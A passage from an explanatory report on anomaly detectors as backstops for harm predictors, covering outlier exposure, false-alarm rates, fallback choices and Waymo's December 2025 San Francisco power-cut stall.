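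This is only a partial solution. In computer-generated scenes where known objects also varied, the method still flagged 18.7% of normal pixels when it caught 95% of the anomalous ones. Someone must also decide which changes the detector should tolerate. If only unfamiliar kinds of objects count as anomalies, fog does not, even though it is a reason to slow down.

### Showing the detector some anomalies

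Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training detectors on a large and varied collection of unrelated examples. The idea is that a network which has learned to be unsure about many irrelevant images will also be unsure about new ones. For a classifier, training minimises this quantity:

error on normal examples + λ × (how far predictions on outliers are from equal probabilities for every class)

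For images, the team set λ, the weight on the second term, to 0.5. They used images from the web as outliers for small photographs, after removing any that appeared in the normal data. They then tested the detector on other collections of anomalies. The table shows the share of normal images flagged when the detector caught 95% of the anomalies.

| Normal data | Without outliers | With outliers |
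|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Photographs in 10 classes | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Scenes in 365 classes | 63.5% | 28.2% |

After training with natural photographs as outliers, the house-number detector could even detect emojis. The variety of the outliers was important, because when the team used images distorted with noise instead, the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) proved that more diverse outliers lower an upper limit on the detector's error, though collecting them is expensive.

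Training an anomaly detector on one kind of anomaly can make it worse at catching other kinds. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors also trained on one class of anomaly. In one experiment, the normal data described ordinary use of mobile-phone frequencies, and the anomalies were kinds of misuse. Training on one kind of misuse raised the share caught from almost 0 to over 93%, both for that kind and for a closely related one. For two less similar kinds, the share caught fell by more than 50%.

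The effect depended on how closely the known anomalies resembled normal data. When pictures of tops were normal and shirts were the known anomaly, the detector got better at catching pullovers, but it did not improve on dissimilar items such as boots and sometimes got much worse. When trainers were the known anomaly, it caught most sandals, boots and bags and hardly changed on other items. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data force larger changes in the scores, which affect unseen anomalies unevenly. Training on both shirts and trainers helped with most items but still made trousers harder to detect.

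These results are compatible with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who used a huge variety of outliers and reported averages over many test sets. Such averages can hide a class that got worse. A driving company's records of past hazards are probably more like Ye's narrow sets than a random sample of the web.

Li and colleagues show that outlier exposure can fail when new objects differ from the outliers used in training. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class called "unseen" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Outlier exposure also cut a classifier's accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered images, so it can worsen the conflict between tolerating changes in familiar objects and detecting new ones.

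Later comparisons mostly support the warning about narrow examples. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 algorithms and, in one experiment on tabular data, varied the share of test anomalies that came from unknown types. When the known anomalies were obvious, specialised detectors trained on them did best if the test contained no unknown types, but fell behind general-purpose classifiers and large models pretrained on many tables as the share of unknown types rose. In an example with metal nuts, one specialised detector gave high scores to known defects and scores near zero to new ones.

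The share of unknown anomaly types hardly affected methods that learned mainly from normal data, but these methods performed poorly overall. A model trained broadly, including on some known anomalies, was therefore often the best choice for detecting unknown ones. This resembles the finding that jailbreak probes transfer better after training on many datasets.

More examples of the same anomaly can make unseen anomalies easier or harder to detect. *IMPACT* (2026) found that adding examples from a single anomaly class made unseen anomalies harder to detect in two time-series datasets, but easier to detect in two larger and more complex ones.

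*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that records of past failures contain mostly severe or easily recognised ones, and models trained on them extrapolate poorly to unprecedented failures. Like Kuhn, it suggests combining such a model with a separate measure of novelty. For a car, this would mean running a harm predictor trained on known hazards alongside an anomaly detector trained without them. Developers could then add each new hazard to the predictor's training without changing what the anomaly detector treats as normal.

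## What does a backstop cost in false alarms, and what should happen when it fires?

An anomaly detector that runs alongside a harm predictor acts as a backstop that can catch hazards the predictor misses, but it also adds false alarms. Dangerous moments are so rare that even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones, so what the car or chatbot does when an alarm goes off matters a great deal. In San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped to ask for help at the same time, and the stopped cars became a hazard.

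### Why most alarms are false

Kuhn's disengagement predictor caught 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of just under 15%. The illustration below applies those figures to a different fleet, Nuro's test cars in California, which averaged 646 miles per disengagement according to Consumer Watchdog.

1. At 30 mph, 646 miles takes about 21.5 hours.
2. That is about 11,070 windows of seven seconds, only one of which comes just before the disengagement.
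3. The predictor flags 15% of the others, which makes about 1,660 false alarms.
4. It has an 86% chance of flagging the one that matters.

The car would raise a false alarm every 47 seconds on average. Safer cars would have more false alarms per failure, because they drive further between failures. At Waymo's rate of one disengagement every 19,234 miles, the same predictor would raise about 49,500 false alarms per disengagement.

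These numbers are rough. Real false alarms would cluster, so a traffic jam might set off ten windows in a row, which a passenger would experience as one long alarm. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) tested an earlier version of the predictor on 14 hours of driving. Its false alarm rate was 20%, which would mean about 2,200 false alarms per disengagement.

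The table shows how far the rate would have to fall for Nuro's cars. The last column assumes that the predictor would still catch 86% of failures.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per hour | False alarms per disengagement | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 77 | 1,660 | 1,930 |
| 1% | 5 | 111 | 129 |
| 0.19% | 1 | 22 | 25 |
| 0.008% | 0.04 | 0.9 | 1 |

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the response. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the harm prevented by responding to a true alarm is greater than the harm caused by responding to a false one, multiplied by the number in the last column. Easing off the accelerator might pass that test at 129 false alarms per true one, but braking to a halt in fast traffic probably would not.

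In practice, a stricter threshold also catches fewer failures. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded people driving ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems and trained models to predict whether the driver would take back control within the next three seconds. At one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers, mostly by detecting the driver's braking or steering as the takeover began. When the team hid those signals and used only data from at least a second before the driver acted, no model caught more than 2%.

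This is much worse than Kuhn's result, though the two are hard to compare. People take over from assistance systems for many reasons besides danger. The BATON models also had to predict the behaviour of drivers absent from the training data, whereas Kuhn's test and training data came from the same fleet.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose a harm predictor misses 40% of new hazards and an anomaly detector misses 30%. The share that both miss is:

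missed by both = share the predictor misses × share of those that the anomaly detector also misses

| Of the hazards the predictor misses, the anomaly detector also misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| 30%, because their errors are independent | 12% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 75%, because the same hazards fool both | 30% |

In the last row, the predictor adds nothing to the anomaly detector, since it catches no hazard that the anomaly detector misses.

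The detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent, even if the detectors work in completely different ways, because some conditions are hard for both. Suppose half of all new hazards appear in daylight, where each detector misses 10%. The other half appear in darkness, where the predictor misses 70% and the anomaly detector 50%. Their overall miss rates are still 40% and 30%. If their errors are independent within each half, 1% of the daylight hazards and 35% of the hazards in darkness get past both detectors. That is 18% of all new hazards, rather than the 12% expected if the errors were independent overall.

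Adding the anomaly detector also increases false alarms. If the predictor flags 1% of safe windows and the anomaly detector flags 5%, together they flag between 5% and 6%. In the earlier illustration, false alarms would rise from 5 an hour to between 26 and 31. Developers could instead require both detectors to agree, which would reduce false alarms to 1% of safe windows or less. But if their errors were independent, the pair would then miss 58% of new hazards, more than either detector alone.

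Published studies seldom report how often two detectors miss the same hazards, but the overlap can be estimated indirectly from results by Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues. Their classifiers for car state, planned path and camera images were each wrong 15% to 21% of the time, compared with 10.9% when combined. If their errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been wrong only 9.2% of the time, so the errors probably overlapped somewhat. Combining the classifiers still helped, perhaps because they respond to different things. The researchers explain that the camera classifier recognises difficult places, such as crowded junctions, several seconds ahead, while the car-state classifier detects sudden braking or swerving just before a failure.

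All three classifiers had trained on the same kinds of failure, so their overlap on new kinds could be larger. The stream monitor for jailbreaks described earlier also added only a modest gain to another detector. Researchers could easily measure the overlap directly by running both detectors on the same held-out hazards and counting how many each caught alone, how many both caught and how many both missed.

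### The experience of network security

Network security has faced this problem for decades. Companies monitor their computer networks for intruders, and many of their tools search for signatures of known attacks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why companies hardly used anomaly detectors as well, despite a large body of research. They gave several reasons:

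- Machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than at finding things that resemble nothing it has seen.
- Mistakes are expensive. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but every false alarm takes up a security analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage.
- Normal traffic varies so much that harmless oddities appear constantly.
- The detector reports that something is unusual without explaining what it means, and the analyst has to work out whether it is an attack.
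- Researchers had few realistic public datasets for testing, and attackers can adapt to whatever detector a company uses.

Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow kind of threat and finding out what a detector responds to, instead of only reporting its scores. They did not conclude that machine learning was useless for security.

Most of these reasons also apply to roads, although a hazard like a fallen mattress doesn't adapt as an attacker does. A review chapter by Rimmer (2022) still treats detecting unlisted attacks as an open research problem. Language models can now interpret alarms, which might spare the analyst some of the work, but their interpretations take time and can be wrong.

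### Choosing a fallback

A security analyst can sometimes investigate an alarm before acting on it, but a moving car has to do something in the meantime. A fallback is what a system does when its normal decisions are judged unreliable, and each kind of fallback has its own drawbacks.

| Fallback | Cost of a false alarm | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | A short delay | A following driver may not expect it |
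| Stopping | A longer delay, and perhaps a blocked lane | The car may stop on a railway crossing, in rising water or in front of an ambulance |
| Asking a remote worker | The worker's time, and a wait | The worker may answer wrongly or too late |
| Refusing a request | An honest user gets no help | The user may need the information in an emergency |
| Sending a case for human review | The reviewer's time, and a wait | A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may approve a dangerous case |

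Developers can combine these responses, starting with the least disruptive, so that the first alarm can often be wrong without causing much inconvenience. A car might slow down at every alarm, ask for help if the alarm persists, and pull over only if the danger seems likely. Anthropic's two-stage filter for its chatbot follows the same principle.

### A fast detector with a slower adviser

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built such a sequence for drones. It has three parts:

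1. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers. The detector compares this with stored lists from normal operation and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. The language model takes about 0.03 seconds.
2. After an alarm, a larger language model judges whether the anomaly is dangerous. If so, it picks one of the safe responses that the designers have specified, such as landing in a field.
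3. While the larger model works, the planning software keeps the drone on a path from which it can still reach its destination or any of the available safe places. This usually means slowing down.

The third part made a large difference in 500 simulated deliveries. The drone always reached the safe place that the language model had chosen, compared with 23% of cases for a planner that prepared escape routes but didn't account for the delay, and 15% for one that began planning only after detecting a danger. These figures don't show whether the language model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of scenes around an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, the rates were 65% and 6%.

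Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone will always reach the chosen safe place if the answer arrives within a set time, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. In their timing tests, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel about 250 metres. Newer models may be faster, but a connection can also fail, and the team left open what the system should do if no answer comes.

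The fast detector also raises more false alarms on data from new sources. In a driving simulator, a version that used camera images flagged 5% of normal scenes when its stored examples included the test routes, and 57% when they did not. If the larger model dismissed nine out of ten of these false alarms, and we again assume seven-second windows, the car would resort to a fallback about 2.6 times an hour on familiar routes and 29 times an hour on new ones.

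The system still relies on a list of safe responses, but that list is much shorter than a list of hazards would be. A drone that can land in a field doesn't need to identify exactly what is wrong with its landing pad. The list fails when the event that causes the alarm also makes the listed responses unavailable or unsafe.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car that is unsure asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Dark traffic lights were a listed hazard with a planned response, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions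 that day.

| Time | What happened, according to Waymo |
|---|---|
| Noon | The cars began to meet dark traffic lights, without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo started recalling some cars because its own depots had lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed down |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspended its service and sped up the parking and recall of its cars |

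Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted under state rules as needing outside help. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic or other drivers caused some of these stops. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so most of the cars had not broken down.

The waiting cars still did harm. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one call took 53 minutes to get through.

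### When every car asks at once

Remote help is efficient because cars usually need it at different times, so a few workers can serve a large fleet. A power cut removes that advantage. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds of a worker's time. Ten workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, which is plenty. Now suppose the lights go out and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 1,200 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer every 40 minutes on average. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 30, which means that about 600 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment. Preventing this would take 40 workers. (These numbers are invented, since SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars.)

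Stopped cars also get in each other's way. Pictures from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others, according to a commentary from CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-help system treats each car separately.

A test of one car at one dark junction would have revealed none of this. Stopping briefly to check is cautious for a single car, and Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new. But the rule became dangerous when hundreds of cars followed it on the same evening.

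Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they are specific to dark traffic lights. An alert that counted all requests would also work for events nobody had listed. Cars could also pull over, if possible, after a set time instead of waiting in a junction for an answer.

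Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should respond to the power cut by requiring some proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could simultaneously disable traffic lights, block roads and cut the mobile connections that remote workers depend on. A fallback that requires a worker's answer would then fail in every car.

Waymo's cars have since got stuck in groups for other reasons. Dozens were stranded in heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm because several cars could not get through flooded streets and were causing traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Making cars more willing to stop for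 water would prevent a repeat of April's accident, in which a car drove into a flood, but it could make jams like these more common.
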